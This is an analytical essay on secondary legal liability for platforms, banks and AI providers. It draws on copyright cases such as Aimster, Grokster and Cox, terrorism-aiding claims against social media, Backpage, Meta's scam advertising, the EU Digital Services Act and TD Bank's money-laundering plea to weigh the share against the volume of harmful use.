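Aimster, a rival service, encrypted its users' messages and files. Its owner, John Deep, argued that the encryption kept him from knowing what they were copying, and that *Sony* protected the service because people could use it lawfully. The federal appeals judge Richard Posner rejected both arguments in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* (Posner, 2003). He also rejected the record companies' claim that a service provider is liable as soon as it knows of infringement.

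Posner used his contrast between the dress shop and the massage parlour to explain why both the record companies and Aimster were wrong. The dress seller is innocent even if he knows which customers are prostitutes, because his shop does little to promote prostitution and threatening such shops with prosecution would do society more harm than good. Posner thought *Sony* resembled this example, yet the seller would be guilty under the record companies' rule. The parlour's owner is guilty even though his employees are capable of giving massages, but Aimster's rule would provide him with a defence.

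When a service has both lawful and infringing uses, Posner wrote, a court needs "some estimate of the respective magnitudes of these uses" before it can find contributory infringement. He didn't say what ratio would be too high, and the case didn't require him to. Aimster's tutorial used only copyrighted music in its examples of file-sharing, and for $4.95 a month its members could download the 40 most popular songs with one click. Posner held that this evidence was enough to shift the burden to Aimster to produce evidence of substantial lawful use.

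Judge Posner himself suggested five lawful uses of Aimster, such as swapping songs by new bands that wanted publicity, or downloading a copy of a CD that the user owned but had left at home. But Aimster had to show that such uses were likely, and it offered no evidence that anyone had ever used the service lawfully. The court upheld an order closing Aimster down until trial.

Shifting the burden matters because a provider usually knows much more about its users than a plaintiff does. If plaintiffs always had to prove the harmful share, a provider could protect itself by never measuring it. Under Posner's approach, once there are signs that a service caters to infringers, a lack of data counts against the provider.

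Posner added a second requirement. Even a service with lawful uses would be liable for substantial infringement unless it could show that preventing or greatly reducing the infringement would be disproportionately costly. The strength of the provider's controls therefore matters as well as its mix of users. Provider A, whose harmful share is 30%, would have to explain why it couldn't cheaply stop the 1% of harmful requests that get past its refusals. Provider B, whose harmful share is only 0.01%, might also have trouble if it had no protections and a court considered 100,000 harmful requests a month substantial. Posner didn't say whether "substantial" referred to a share or a volume.

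### Wilful blindness

Deep's encryption didn't help him, because the law treats wilful blindness as knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if he strongly suspects wrongdoing and takes steps to avoid confirming it. Posner compared Deep with a drug trafficker who pretended to be busy under the hood of his car while the drugs changed hands.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave a stricter definition of willful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that Ochoa discusses. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must deliberately act to avoid learning it. Recklessness and negligence aren't enough.

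Under that definition, an AI provider that has never tried to detect fraud may be careless without being wilfully blind. A provider comes much closer to wilful blindness if its engineers test a fraud detector, the detector flags thousands of accounts, and an executive orders them to delete the results and stop testing so that the company can deny knowing. A provider that encrypts conversations or deletes them quickly to protect its users' privacy is in a better position, because it has an honest reason for not looking. Posner accepted that encryption has real benefits and said that providing it doesn't by itself make a company liable. Aimster, however, offered no evidence that its encryption added important value to the service or saved significant cost.

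### The 10% that split the Court in *Grokster*

Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let users' computers find and copy files directly from each other, without a central index like Napster's, so neither company could see what people were copying. Film studios and record companies sued them. The lower courts ruled for Grokster and StreamCast because the software had lawful uses and the two companies didn't know of specific infringements in time to prevent them.

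In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), reprinted by FindLaw, the plaintiffs asked the U.S. Supreme Court to quantify the *Sony* test, or at least to hold that a product used "principally" for infringement fails it. Their statistician, Ingram Olkin, had searched one of the file-sharing networks and classified 75% of the available files as infringing and another 15% as likely infringing.

Six justices addressed whether the remaining 10% was enough, and they split three to three. Breyer, joined by O'Connor and John Paul Stevens (who had written the majority opinion in *Sony*), thought it was, noting that 10% was close to the 9% of authorised recordings in *Sony*. He conceded that 10% might be too little if that share would never grow, but he expected lawful file-sharing to expand as people exchanged more research data, free software, old films and recordings of their own. He read *Sony* as allowing liability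 for distributing a product only if people will use it "almost exclusively" to infringe.

Breyer mainly worried that a stricter test would make liability hard to predict. Inventors who had to defend their products with business plans and forecasts of lawful use would have to guess how a court would later judge those rough estimates. A wrong guess could be ruinous, since the law then allowed damages of up to $30,000 for each infringed work even if the infringement wasn't wilful. He also doubted that judges could settle technical disputes, such as whether Grokster could have filtered out infringing files. He acknowledged that a stricter test would probably bring copyright owners more money, but he wasn't convinced that this would outweigh the harm to new technology.

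Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by William Rehnquist and Anthony Kennedy, thought the lower courts had accepted flimsy evidence. Much of it consisted of statements from people who liked the idea of file-sharing. One witness said he welcomed the sharing of his film collection on Grokster, but admitted when questioned that he didn't understand what Grokster was. Ginsburg also noted that Olkin didn't have enough information to say whether the last 10% of files were infringing, though Breyer had treated them all as lawful.

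Ginsburg also answered the argument from the volume of lawful use. She thought that a large number of lawful copies didn't show that the lawful use was substantial, because it might only reflect how many files people were sharing altogether, and it might be "dwarfed by" that total. For example, if people share a billion files in a month and 10% of them are lawful, the software's defenders can point to 100 million lawful copies, but there are also 900 million infringing ones.

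Ginsburg criticised the lower courts for failing to separate the uses of Grokster's and StreamCast's products from those of file-sharing in general. Universities and government agencies used similar networks for their own work, and counting their files would make the lawful share look larger. Breyer took the wider view because he wanted to protect the development of the technology, whether or not Grokster itself had any interest in lawful uses. The same choice between judging the product and judging the technology arises with AI, since a chatbot built to write scam emails may have almost no honest customers even though the language model underneath it has millions.

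Olkin's percentages were also flawed because he counted the files available on the network, while infringement depends on what people download. If users download each infringing file five times as often as each lawful one, a network with 90% infringing files has about 98% infringing downloads. Neither opinion resolved this problem. The Court acknowledged in its main opinion that nobody could say how often people used the software to get unprotected material, but Grokster and StreamCast had conceded that most downloads were infringing.

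### How the majority used volume

All nine justices agreed on a way to decide the case without choosing between Breyer and Ginsburg. Justice David Souter wrote that *Sony* only stops courts from inferring bad intent from the sale of a product with substantial lawful uses. It doesn't protect a company when there is other evidence of intent. Under the inducement rule, a company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", and shows this through its words or actions, is liable for the resulting infringement however many lawful uses the product has.

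There was strong evidence that StreamCast and Grokster meant to promote infringement. StreamCast had drafted advertisements offering its software as the best alternative to Napster, and its chief technology officer wrote that the goal was to get sued, as the best way to get into the news. Both companies helped users who asked how to play copyrighted films. Neither tried to filter out infringing files, and StreamCast blocked the internet addresses of organisations that it thought were monitoring its network.

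Souter cited the volume of infringement as a reason to let copyright owners sue distributors. People had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software and were sharing billions of files a month, so suing each infringer might be impossible. He also used the volume as evidence that infringement had actually happened, which an inducement claim requires.

Third, Souter treated volume as evidence of intent. Grokster and StreamCast gave their software away and earned money by showing advertisements to its users. More use meant more revenue, and most of the use was infringing, so their businesses depended on a high volume of infringement. Souter said this evidence wouldn't have been enough alone to show unlawful intent, but it supported the other evidence.

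That inference depends on the share of infringing use as well as the volume. Provider B may also earn more when people use its model more, but if the 100,000 harmful requests it serves each month disappeared, it would lose 0.01% of its traffic, whereas Grokster would have lost most of its audience without infringing use. As in *Lauria*, the inference is strong only if the unlawful use brings in much of the company's income.

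### *Cox* and the end of liability for knowledge

Before 2026, lower courts generally allowed a third route to contributory liability, besides inducement and selling a product with no substantial lawful use. A company could be liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. Record companies, including Sony's music business, used this route to win their $1 billion verdict against Cox.

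According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Cox had about six million subscribers and received 163,148 infringement notices from the record companies' agent in roughly two years. If each notice had concerned a different subscriber, the notices would have covered 2.7% of subscribers, but some subscribers received many, so the actual share must have been lower. The notices don't show what share of all subscribers infringed, because they covered only infringement that the agent detected.

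Cox's policy was to warn subscribers, then suspend their service, and consider cutting them off completely after 13 notices. It cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, or about one for every 5,100 notices, while disconnecting hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said in its defence that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified to it. The Court didn't need to decide whether Cox had done enough.

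Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, limited contributory liability to inducement and services tailored to infringement. A service is tailored to infringement if it isn't capable of substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Cox had discouraged infringement, and internet access has many lawful uses, so the verdict could not stand. Thomas said knowing about infringement and doing too little to prevent it can't be enough for liability.

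This leaves little of Posner's approach in *Aimster* for contributory infringement. A court can still ask whether a service has substantial lawful uses, but a provider with such uses no longer has to show that prevention would be disproportionately costly. Wilful blindness also loses most of its importance here, because it can only substitute for knowledge. Deliberately avoiding the facts can still help to show a bad purpose, as it did when StreamCast blocked those monitoring its network. The doctrine also still matters for crimes and civil wrongs that require knowledge.

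Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to two routes. She argued that earlier decisions had left room for others, including ordinary aiding and abetting. Under the majority's rule, a provider would not be liable for knowingly selling a connection to a company whose website hosts only pirated works, or for signing up a customer who says another provider has just cut him off for piracy. She added that the rule made the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 almost pointless. The act protects internet providers from some copyright claims if they have a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers, but providers who face no liability don't need that protection.

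Sotomayor's examples show that the majority's test depends on the uses of the service as a whole. Even if a provider knows that a customer uses the service only to infringe, the service still has plenty of lawful uses because of its other customers. The test therefore gives a provider no reason to remove its worst customers.

Sotomayor would have cleared Cox because it didn't know who was infringing. A notice identified only an internet connection, which might belong to a family, a hospital or a smaller internet provider with thousands of customers. That reasoning would protect many AI providers less well. A company that runs its own chatbot can often see exactly what was requested and from which account, although several people may share an account. If a later court or Congress adopted Sotomayor's approach, an AI provider that kept serving an account it knew was being used to infringe would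 be at greater risk than Cox was.

### The bar for a general-purpose AI model

The surviving share-based test requires a product or service to have substantial lawful uses, now or in prospect. Thomas took the wording from Ginsburg's opinion in *Grokster*, but he didn't say how much evidence a company must produce, or whether 10% lawful use is enough. Breyer and Blackmun would have reserved liability for products that people use almost entirely to infringe. Ginsburg was stricter about evidence, but she was describing products with "overwhelming" infringing use. No majority has accepted the *Grokster* plaintiffs' proposal that a product should fail the test if its principal use is unlawful. The law is therefore uncertain mostly where around 90% or more of the use is unlawful.

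If a court applied this test to all kinds of misuse and required at least 10% of use to be lawful, Provider A would pass easily, because 70% of its requests are harmless. Provider B serves 999.9 million harmless requests a month. To fail, it would also have to serve about 9 billion harmful ones, 90,000 times as many as it does now. A general-purpose model with many ordinary users is unlikely to come near that limit.

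A specialised product built on B's model could fail the test even though the model itself would still pass. If someone builds a tool that only removes watermarks from photographers' pictures and copies the pictures for resale, a court could judge that tool by its own uses. Courts haven't settled whether they would also examine a single feature of a large AI service separately. If they did, the provider's harmful share could be very different.

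Passing the test also doesn't protect a provider that encourages infringement. If B advertised its model as a way to get the text of new novels without paying for them, it could be liable for inducement even if 99.99% of its use was lawful. Because the advertisement would state B's purpose, a low harmful share would be weak evidence that B didn't intend infringement.

The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder to hold AI companies liable when users generate infringing material, and notes that Congress could change this by writing its own standard into the Copyright Act. The decision governs contributory copyright infringement, so it doesn't directly settle claims over fraud or hacking. In trademark law, the Supreme Court has said that a company can be liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. Ochoa predicts that defendants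 in trademark cases will use *Cox* to attack that rule.

*Cox* also did not change vicarious copyright liability, and Ochoa expects copyright owners to rely on it more. The record companies lost their vicarious liability claim in the appeals court, which found that Cox didn't profit directly from infringement because its subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. The court reached this finding even though peer-to-peer file-sharing made up 13% of Cox's traffic. AI providers that charge a flat subscription could make the same argument. It would be harder for those that charge for each piece of text a model processes, because the customer pays more with every infringing request.

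## Judging a platform with billions of users

Cox had about six million subscribers. The largest social media companies have billions of users. If one user in 100,000 is a criminal, a platform with two billion users serves 20,000 criminals, and its managers can be sure it serves criminals before they identify any. In 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether that kind of knowledge makes a platform responsible for terrorism.

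### A terrorist group among the users

In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of the terrorist group ISIS. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, which owns YouTube. They relied on a 2016 law that lets victims claim damages from anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance".

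According to the official summary of the decision, reprinted in Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family claimed that ISIS had used the platforms for years to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda. They said the companies' recommendation algorithms showed ISIS's posts to the people most likely to be interested, and that the companies earned money from advertisements placed beside the posts. They also said the companies knew ISIS was on the platforms and did too little to remove it. The case never reached trial, so the Court had to assume these claims were true, but it still ruled unanimously for the companies.

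Congress had told judges to decide such cases by following *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), which was about a burglar. His live-in companion acted as his "banker, bookkeeper, recordkeeper, and secretary", as Hoover (2023) recounts in *For Better or Worse, the Supreme Court Rewrote JASTA*. He killed a man during a burglary. She wasn't there and didn't know he was planning to burgle that house, but the court held her liable for the death. It listed six factors that help to show whether someone's assistance was substantial:

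1. the nature of the wrongful act
2. the amount of assistance
3. whether the defendant was present
4. the defendant's relationship to the wrongdoer
5. the defendant's state of mind
6. how long the assistance lasted

The list doesn't include the share of a defendant's customers who are wrongdoers. The amount and duration of assistance are closer to volume, but they measure the help that one wrongdoer received, not the total harm that a company's customers do.

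The appeals court had considered the six factors one by one and let the family's suit go ahead, largely because the platforms were so valuable to ISIS. The Supreme Court thought this missed the purpose of the factors, which is to determine whether the defendant consciously and culpably took part in the wrong. Courts have to weigh knowledge and assistance together, so weak evidence of one requires stronger evidence of the other.

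The Court accepted that the companies knew they were playing some role in ISIS's activities. But ISIS had opened accounts and uploaded posts on the same terms as everyone else, and the algorithms matched any kind of content with the users likely to view it. Nobody alleged that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack. SCOTUSblog quotes the Court as saying that the companies' relationship with ISIS was the same as with their "billion-plus other users: arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent".

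The remaining complaint was that the companies hadn't removed enough, but the family couldn't point to any legal duty to cut off customers who use a communications service for crime. Twitter's lawyer had warned in his brief that "a plaintiff can always allege that a defendant could have done more", according to Courthouse News. The justices similarly worried that if knowing about wrongdoers and failing to stop them were enough, every telephone and email company would be liable for its customers' crimes.

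When the Court mentioned a billion other users, it was comparing how the companies treated ISIS with how they treated everyone else, not making an argument from share. The Bulwark's *Unanimous Supreme Court Keeps Hands Off Tech Platforms and Online Hate* objects that the other users, unlike ISIS, are not plotting attacks. This criticism is fair if a company can tell the two groups apart. Treating a known terrorist like any other customer is a choice, and that choice is harder to call passive once an employee has looked at the account.

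### Could volume alone be enough?

The Court left an exception for "pervasive, systemic, and culpable" assistance to a whole series of crimes, which came up again in Mexico's suit against the gun manufacturers. The Court's example was the burglar's companion. She had kept the books for the whole business, so the Court regarded her as having aided every burglary. The justices found that the platforms had given ISIS no comparable assistance.

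A huge volume of harmful use would probably not meet that description on its own. It could make the assistance pervasive, and a defendant that gives extensive help may be liable on weaker evidence of its state of mind. But the assistance must also be culpable, and nothing in the decision suggests that quantity can replace culpability altogether. The family had already alleged heavy use over several years, and doubling the number of ISIS posts would not have helped their case, just as doubling the number of smuggled guns would not have helped Mexico's.

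Quantity did matter to one of the claims. The family alleged that Google had reviewed ISIS videos and approved them for a program that shares advertising revenue with uploaders. Paying a terrorist group after reviewing its videos is much closer to active help than failing to delete them. But the family didn't specify how much money was involved, and the Court remarked that it might have been $50 for a single video. Evidence of $5 million would have made this claim far stronger. The relevant amount was still only what Google paid a group whose videos it had reviewed, which is much narrower than the volume of harmful use on YouTube.

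Hoover complains that the Court never explained how systematic the help must be, or when remote support is enough. Howe on the Court (2023) reports that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately to stress that the ruling was "narrow in important respects". The main opinion also allows judges to infer culpable help more easily when the defendant's actions are directly linked to the wrong. An AI provider might have that link if its model wrote the message that cheated a victim, but the victim would still have to show that the provider was culpable.

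### Backpage

Backpage was a classified advertising website. Federal prosecutors said it had brought in half a billion dollars since 2004, mostly from advertisements for escorts and massages, according to battlefordsNOW's *Backpage.com, CEO plead guilty to state, US charges* (2018). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Backpage's Co-founder and CEO, As Well As Several Backpage-Related Corporate Entities* describes the plea agreement in which Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, admitted he had long known that the great majority of the "escort" and "adult" advertisements were for prostitution.

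If, for example, adult advertisements brought in 90% of Backpage's revenue and 90% of that came from prostitution, the unlawful share of its revenue was 81%. Prosecutors' "mostly" and Ferrer's "great majority" aren't precise enough to calculate the actual share, but they put Backpage much nearer to the directory of prostitutes in *Lauria* than to Twitter.

A share that high changes what a company knows about each customer. Ferrer could have picked almost any escort advertisement and been fairly sure it was for prostitution, whereas Provider B can infer little about any one request from its harmful share of 0.01%. Twitter's successful defence, that it treated all users alike, would also have been weak for Ferrer, because a company that treats all customers alike when most are breaking the law has in effect designed its service for lawbreakers.

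Prosecutors had much more evidence than the share of harmful use. Ferrer admitted that he and his colleagues removed words and pictures that revealed the prostitution and published the edited advertisements. Someone counting only deletions might have mistaken this for diligent moderation. When credit card companies refused to deal with Backpage, he helped disguise its charges as payments to other websites. The sales director, Dan Hyer, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that involved copying adult advertisements from its rival Craigslist and giving sex workers free advertising to win their business, as Fortune (2018) reports.

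In April 2018 the government seized Backpage's website and charged seven people in a 93-count indictment that included facilitating prostitution and money laundering. Ferrer pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and the company pleaded guilty to money-laundering conspiracy. Five other defendants went on trial in 2023. The jury convicted the co-founder Michael Lacey on one money-laundering count but couldn't agree on most of the charges against him. It convicted two other executives of conspiracy and money laundering, and acquitted two managers. Even at a business like this, the share of harmful use didn't establish what each person knew and intended. The government also reached a settlement to keep $215 million in assets traceable to Backpage's profits, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Agrees to $215 Million Settlement Agreement*.

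Backpage had survived earlier lawsuits with the help of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. In 2016 a federal appeals court relied on it to reject a suit by young women whom traffickers had advertised on Backpage when they were minors. The protection depends on who created the material, and a site doesn't lose it just because most of its material is unlawful. The Supreme Court had planned to consider the limits of Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a companion to the Twitter case, but avoided the question, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains.

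Section 230 has never blocked federal criminal charges, so prosecutors didn't need a new law to charge Backpage. Congress still passed one, and the president signed it a few days after the seizure. The 2018 act lets states prosecute platforms for sex trafficking and lets victims sue platforms that knowingly take part in it. It also makes it a federal crime to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence rises from 10 years to 25 if the defendant promotes or facilitates the prostitution of five or more people. That is a very low volume threshold, and it matters only after prosecutors have proved intent.

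### Meta's scam advertisements

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, falls between Twitter and Backpage. Its staff estimated that scams and other banned advertising made up a noticeable share of its revenue, and that the volume of scam ads was enormous. Reuters published these estimates in November 2025 after seeing internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes reprinted the story on its page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

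| What Meta's staff estimated in 2024 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue from advertisements for scams and banned goods | $16 billion, or 10.1% of annual revenue |
| Annual revenue from "higher risk" scam advertisements, which show clear signs of fraud | $7 billion |
| "Higher risk" scam advertisements shown to users | 15 billion a day |
| Scam attempts outside paid advertising, such as fake dating profiles | 22 billion a day |

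The 10.1% estimate covers illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as scams. The $7 billion from "higher risk" scam advertisements is only about 4.4% of revenue. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he wouldn't give a corrected figure. The published documents also don't include the total number of advertisements people saw, so no one can compare it with the 15 billion to calculate what proportion were scams.

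The 15 billion also counts every time a user sees an advertisement. Stone said in response to the story that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. Dividing one figure by the other would be a mistake, since one advertisement can appear on millions of screens.

Meta's staff also estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. Like the share of convicted doctors who bought from Direct Sales (27%), this figure depends partly on the company's market share. An internal review in the documents is better evidence about Meta's controls. It concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google.

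Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain that it was committing fraud. If the systems accurately rated ten advertisers as 90% likely to be fraudulent, about nine of them would be frauds, and Meta would let all ten keep advertising. It charged such advertisers more in its auctions, a policy it called "penalty bids".

*Lauria* treated overcharging criminals as one sign that a supplier has a stake in their crimes. Stone said that Meta charged suspected scammers more to make them less competitive, and that tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. If that is true, the higher prices are poor evidence that Meta wanted the scams to succeed. Meta's rules for blocking advertisers look worse for the company. A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some big spenders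 could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. The Supreme Court had noted that nobody accused Twitter of giving ISIS special treatment, but a plaintiff could argue that Meta gave special treatment to the suspected scammers who spent the most.

In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would lose more than 0.15% of the company's revenue, or about $135 million. According to an internal document from late 2024, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements with a higher legal risk. Even if the team never blocked an honest advertiser by mistake, the limit would have let it remove only about 4% of that income. Stone said the 0.15% was not a hard limit.

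Managers set their targets as shares of revenue, aiming to reduce the 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. A growing company can meet targets like these without reducing the volume much. Schuettler (2026) reports in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* that Meta's revenue was more than $200 billion in 2025, and 7.3% of $200 billion is $14.6 billion. If Meta had met the first target for the whole of that year, it would have cut the share by 28% but the dollar amount by only about 9%.

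A second Reuters story, from December 2025, suggests Meta could have moved faster. Advertisers in China brought in more than $18 billion in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% of that revenue came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and by the middle of 2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams. In a negligence case, the fall from 19% to 9% could be more useful to a plaintiff than either the share or the volume alone, because it shows what precautions were available and how well they worked.

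### Lawsuits over scams

Section 230 makes such a negligence case hard to bring. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit over "swarms" of fake cryptocurrency apps in Google's app store, holding that Section 230 barred the claims. The plaintiffs had accused Google of falsely advertising the store as safe, and they may try again, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America is fighting the same defence in its suit against Meta.

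Plaintiffs have therefore focused on what the company itself did or said. Santa Clara County in California sued Meta over scam advertisements in May 2026, and in October Rhode Island became the first state to sue over them. Rhode Island cites the 10% and 15 billion figures to show what Meta knew. It also alleges that Meta helped design the advertisements, used its data to aim them at vulnerable people and misled the public about its efforts to stop fraud, according to the Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*. Meta calls the suit unfounded and says it has removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in the past year, as Horwitz and Paul (2026) report in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*.

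Rhode Island wants a penalty for each violation, so a court that found Meta liable would have to decide what to count. A privacy case in New Mexico shows how much the count can matter. A jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law almost 44 million times by misleading users about privacy and other matters, although the judge pointed to only 26 deceptive statements. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, Meta would have owed nearly $219.5 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the judge reduced this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Meta plans to appeal.

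The numbers would be even less manageable if every showing of a scam advertisement were a violation. Meta has somewhat more than three billion users, so 15 billion showings a day is between four and five per user. If Rhode Island's 1.1 million or so residents are typical users, they might see four or five million of these advertisements a day. At $5,000 each, the penalties would exceed Meta's market value of $1.8 trillion within about three months. A flat charge per harmful event works only if the charge is tiny or the judge can reduce the total.

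### The European Union's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess every year how their services could contribute to systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, elections or public health. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. A regulator can enforce these duties without proving that a platform aided a particular crime. The duties apply to platforms that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

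The threshold is based on the total number of users, however few of them do harm. A platform with 50 million harmless users has to carry out the assessment, while one with five million users, mostly swindlers, doesn't. Smaller platforms still have other duties, such as providing a way to report illegal content, and can become liable for such content if they know about it and don't act quickly.

Once a platform is over the threshold, the amount of harm becomes relevant because the platform has to consider how severe and how probable each risk is. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Millions of these advertisements had been viewed billions of times in the EU, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The alleged breach,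 however, is poor risk assessment and weak countermeasures. The Commission said that Meta had failed to act against fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, and that the risk had remained largely unchanged over four annual reports. It wants Meta to verify its advertisers' identities and share warnings with banks. Meta can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The fine must reflect the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach. Scams and banned goods bring in an estimated 10.1% of Meta's revenue, so even the largest possible fine would be less than one year's income from them. If that share fell to 5.8%, Meta's target for 2027, the largest fine would be slightly more than a year's income from them.

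Fines under the act have been much smaller than the maximum. The Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in December 2025 and the shopping site Temu €200 million in May 2026, according to PPC Land. Meta's staff had expected penalties of up to $1 billion for scam advertisements, but according to one internal document, the company's income from the riskiest ones almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators.

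## Judging a bank by its controls and by the money laundered

The Digital Services Act judges a platform partly by how it manages its risks, and American law has treated banks in a similar way for decades. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations require a bank to run an anti-money-laundering (AML) programme, which means checking customers, monitoring their transactions and reporting suspicious ones. Some of the money that passes through any large bank comes from crime, and the Act and its regulations don't limit how much. A bank that wilfully fails to run an AML programme commits an offence even if prosecutors can't show that anyone laundered money through it.

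### What the law asks of a bank

1. **Know the customer.** The bank collects a person's name, date of birth, address and identification number. For a company, it also identifies the main owners and someone who runs the business. It learns what the customer does, so that it knows roughly what activity to expect.
2. **Monitor transactions.** Software compares transactions with rules, known as scenarios. One scenario might look for repeated cash deposits just under $10,000. A match produces an alert, and an analyst decides whether there is an innocent explanation.
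3. **Report.** The bank reports every cash transaction above $10,000. It must also file a suspicious activity report if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime. It doesn't have to prove the crime. The reports go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), and the bank can't tell the customer that it has filed one.
4. **Keep the programme working.** Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Proposes New Rule* (2026) lists the four required parts: internal policies and controls, independent testing, a compliance officer and staff training.

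Suppose a jeweller tells his bank to expect $20,000 a month in cash and then deposits $900,000. The bank's monitoring software should raise an alert, and the bank should report him if he can't explain the money. If he fools a careful analyst with forged invoices, the bank has helped to launder money but hasn't committed an offence. A bank that left the software off to save money may have committed an offence even if the jeweller is honest.

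Criminal liability for a bad programme requires wilfulness, and wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge. The programme has to suit the bank's risks. A bank that handles cash from a drug-smuggling route needs stronger controls than one that lends to dentists. The amount of dirty money a bank should expect therefore affects its duty, but prosecutors don't have to measure how much it actually received.

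### TD Bank's unmonitored trillions

In October 2024 TD Bank, then the tenth-largest American bank, pleaded guilty to conspiring to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme, file inaccurate reports of cash transactions and launder money. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the bank's automated monitoring excluded most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, which handles wages and bills. Between January 2018 and April 2024 the bank failed to monitor 92% of its total transaction volume, lawful and unlawful, or about $18.3 trillion.

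The bank had known about its problems for years. Regulators and its own auditors repeatedly raised concerns, but executives insisted on a flat budget while profits grew, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). From 2014 until late 2022, the bank added no monitoring scenarios, although it introduced new products, including the payment service Zelle. It let more than $5 billion pass through accounts it had already decided to close.

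Three money-laundering networks took advantage:

- One put more than $470 million through the bank, mostly as large cash deposits into accounts in other people's names. It gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep them processing the deposits.
- A jewellery business moved nearly $120 million through shell accounts before TD reported it.
- Another network deposited money in the United States and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia. Five employees helped by issuing dozens of cards, and about $39 million went through this way.

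The Justice Department puts the total at more than $670 million, though these three figures add up to about $630 million. Dividing $670 million by $18.3 trillion gives 0.004%, or about one dollar in 27,000.

That fraction isn't an estimate of TD's share of dirty money. The $18.3 trillion covers January 2018 to April 2024, while the $670 million covers 2019 to 2023, according to the Justice Department. Some of the networks' money may also have passed through channels that TD did monitor. Most importantly, the $670 million includes only the networks that investigators found, and a bank that doesn't monitor 92% of its transactions will miss many others.

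The small fraction was no defence because TD's main crime was failing to run a working anti-money-laundering programme, which exists partly to find out how much dirty money there is. If a low share of known laundering excused a bank, the bank could improve its defence by monitoring less. In *Aimster*, Judge Posner avoided the same problem by counting a lack of data against the provider. The money-laundering charge required a conspiracy to launder, but prosecutors didn't have to show that the sum exceeded any share of TD's business.

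The fine didn't depend on the sum laundered either. Monaco explained in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank’s Guilty Plea* that the law allows a fine of up to $500,000 for each day a bank lacks a functioning programme. Prosecutors counted every day from the beginning of 2014 to the end of October 2023, a total of 3,591 days, which comes to about $1.8 billion. TD received a 20% reduction for partial cooperation and remediation, leaving about $1.44 billion, very close to the actual fine of $1.43 billion.

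TD also forfeited $452 million. Forfeiture usually depends on the money involved in a crime, so it is closer to a penalty based on volume. A bank regulator barred TD's American banks from growing beyond $434 billion in assets. A cap like this stops a company from adding customers faster than it improves its controls.

### What the penalties track

Three other well-known cases show how loosely penalties can follow the amount of dirty money.

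| Case | Money identified | Penalty | Penalty divided by money |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC, 2012 | $881 million in drug proceeds | $1.92 billion | 2.2 |
| NatWest, 2021 | £365 million deposited by one customer | £265 million | 0.7 |
| Binance, 2023 | $899 million in trades between American and Iranian users | $4.32 billion | 4.8 |
| TD Bank, 2024 | $670 million laundered | $1.89 billion, to the Justice Department | 2.8 |

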